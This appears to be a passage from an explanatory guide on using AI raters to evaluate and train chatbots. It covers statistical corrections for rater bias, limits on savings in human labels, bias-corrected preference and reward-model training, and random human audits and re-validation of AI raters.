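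*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared prediction-powered inference with a related method, DSL, on four collections of short texts. On average, both gave results closer to the reference than a small number of expert labels alone did. DSL did better overall but was less consistent. The comparison treated the expert labels as the truth, and neither method can correct errors in the human labels.

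### A limit on the savings

Uncorrected AI ratings can badly mislead a developer who is testing a new chatbot that may be better than any existing model, which is when an AI rater is most tempting. Suppose the rater's answers to a set of yes/no questions serve as the answer key. If every new chatbot correctly answers all the questions that the rater does, plus some that the rater gets wrong, each extra correct answer counts as a mistake. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking of the chatbots is then exactly reversed.

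Prediction-powered inference can correct this, but Dorner and colleagues also prove a limit on how many human labels it saves. With unlimited AI ratings, the weighted version multiplies the effective number of human labels by

1 / (1 − *ρ*²),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the AI verdicts and the truth. If the rater's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the chatbot's answers are, *ρ*² can't exceed one half. The AI ratings can then at most double the effective sample, which means that they save at most half of the human labels.

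For example, a rater with 90% sensitivity and specificity multiplies the effective number of human labels by 2.8 when it judges a chatbot that is right half the time, but by only 1.6 when the chatbot is right 90% of the time. The gain is smaller because the better chatbot makes so few mistakes that half of the answers the rater marks as wrong are correct.

High agreement does not guarantee that an AI rater will reduce the number of human labels needed. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a rater that marks a random 95% of its answers as correct agrees with the truth on 90.5% of them. But its ratings have zero correlation with the truth, so they are useless for this purpose.

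The limit holds for any unbiased method that uses yes/no verdicts and randomly chosen human labels, without modelling how the rater's errors depend on the question. A rater can save more human labels if checking an answer is easier than producing it. If the rater makes half as many mistakes as the chatbot, the maximum factor rises from two to four. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the factor was usually below two, and often far below. With yes/no verdicts, it exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

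### Training on mixed labels

Developers can apply similar corrections when they use labels for training. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, adapted a method called direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. Training minimises a loss, a number that shows how badly the chatbot fits the labels. They calculate the loss on a large set of AI labels, then subtract

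average of (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label)

over a small set of pairs that have both. This is prediction-powered inference applied to the loss instead of a rate. Weights correct for differences between the two sets of replies.

Xia and colleagues deliberately gave their AI raters biases, such as a preference for longer summaries, so that they agreed with the target labels only 63% to 67% of the time. About 20% of the training pairs had target labels. The table shows how often the resulting models' replies beat a comparison reply:

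| Task | Mixed labels, uncorrected | Mixed labels, corrected | Target labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed between a quarter and just over half of the gap to training on target labels alone. With target labels for only 5% of pairs, it still raised the win rate for summaries from 67.1% to 69.5%. However, models rather than people labelled the experiment's small "human" sets. A sentiment model labelled the film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the rest. Haiku also judged the results for summaries and dialogue in the table. With a GPT model as the judge, the gain from 5% target labels almost disappeared (69.5% to 69.9%). The experiment shows that the method can bring a chatbot closer to a trusted source of labels, but it doesn't show how well the method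 would work with inconsistent human labels.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, correct the labels used to train a reward model. They first estimate two probabilities for each item: that a good reply got a bad label, and that a bad reply got a good one. They fit these estimates by comparing the noisy items with similar items in a small trusted set. If *μ* and *ν* are the two probabilities and the observed label *r* is 1 for good and 0 for bad, the corrected label is

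(*r* − *ν*) / (1 − *μ* − *ν*).

This is the rate correction applied to one label, with sensitivity 1 − *μ* and specificity 1 − *ν*. It has the same weakness when the rater's accuracy is near chance. With both error rates at 10%, a label of 1 becomes 1.125 and a label of 0 becomes −0.125. At 40%, they become 3 and −2, so a few uncertain items can have a large influence on training.

Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the labels in three datasets clean and added simulated errors to the rest. On a safety dataset, the reward model explained 65% of the variation in the true labels without correction and 80% with it. Correcting with a single error rate for all items gave only 69%. When they used the reward models to train the chatbot Qwen3-8B, its score on HarmBench, a safety test, rose from 0.665 to 0.794.

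The clean labels account for only part of that gain, because the best method without them already explained 77% of the variation. The labels were clean only in the sense that Pan and colleagues had not added errors to them. In UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets, a language model produced the original labels. The simulated errors may also be easier to correct than a real rater's.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* used human labels to guide the collection of AI labels instead of correcting them with a formula. People carefully checked a "gold" set of response pairs, and language models labelled a larger "silver" set. After each round of training on the silver labels, the developers tested the reward model on the gold set and looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong. They collected up to eight new pairs for each mistake and fewer for each pair it got right with confidence. Language models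 then labelled the new pairs, using similar gold examples as a guide.

Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. The developers then used the resulting reward models to filter a much larger collection without further human work, and ended up with 26 million pairs. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on them averaged 79.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for an earlier open model with 70 billion parameters. The developers also tested the process with parts removed, and report that the results confirmed the value of both the human labels and the AI labels guided by them. Their annotators could consult search engines and language models, so some AI errors may have entered the gold set too.

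Concentrating extra pairs on a reward model's mistakes is a good way to improve it. But those pairs over-represent the kinds of cases it gets wrong, so a developer who wants to know its error rate has to keep a separate random sample.

### Auditing what the AI rater approved

Once an AI rater is in use, people tend to see only the items it passed on to them and the decisions that users appealed. They miss the bad replies that it confidently approved, just as re-checking only disagreements misses shared mistakes. The developer needs regular human audits of randomly chosen items, including approved ones. The auditors should not see the AI rater's verdict, and the sample should mix approved and rejected items so that the auditors can't guess the verdict.

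If 1% of approved replies are actually bad, a random audit of 300 approvals has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Estimating that rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 approvals. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* examines how many human labels it takes to assess an AI rater and how to choose which items to label.

Auditors can check extra items on risky topics, such as drug doses. The developer then needs to weight each topic's result by that topic's share of approvals, as with the difficulty levels in the section on spectrum bias.

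### Re-validating after a change

After changing the AI rater's model or instructions, a developer can run the old and new versions on the same human-labeled items before relying on the new one. Medical laboratories commonly do this with patient samples when they change the chemicals or equipment for a test. The existing human labels are still valid, so the comparison requires only new AI ratings. If the developer adjusted the instructions to improve results on those items, the final check needs new human-labeled items.

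The developer also has to reset any confidence thresholds and re-estimate sensitivity and specificity. A new model may give the same verdicts with more confidence, in which case fewer items would fall below the old threshold and go to people. A small change in specificity can noticeably alter a corrected rate, as the earlier example showed.

When the chatbot or its users change, the old items no longer represent the traffic, and people have to label a new random sample. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem for models fine-tuned as raters, including how well they perform as the models they judge change.

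When changes are gradual, there is no obvious time to repeat the validation, so laboratories also run control samples with known values and investigate results outside set limits. A developer can use audits similarly. If 1% of approvals are normally bad, a monthly audit of 300 approvals should find about three bad ones. It would find eight or more by chance only about once in 100 months, so the developer could investigate whenever an audit finds at least eight. If the true rate tripled to 3%, a single audit would find that many about two times in three. The developer could then send the affected kinds of reply back to people until the AI rater passes a new validation.
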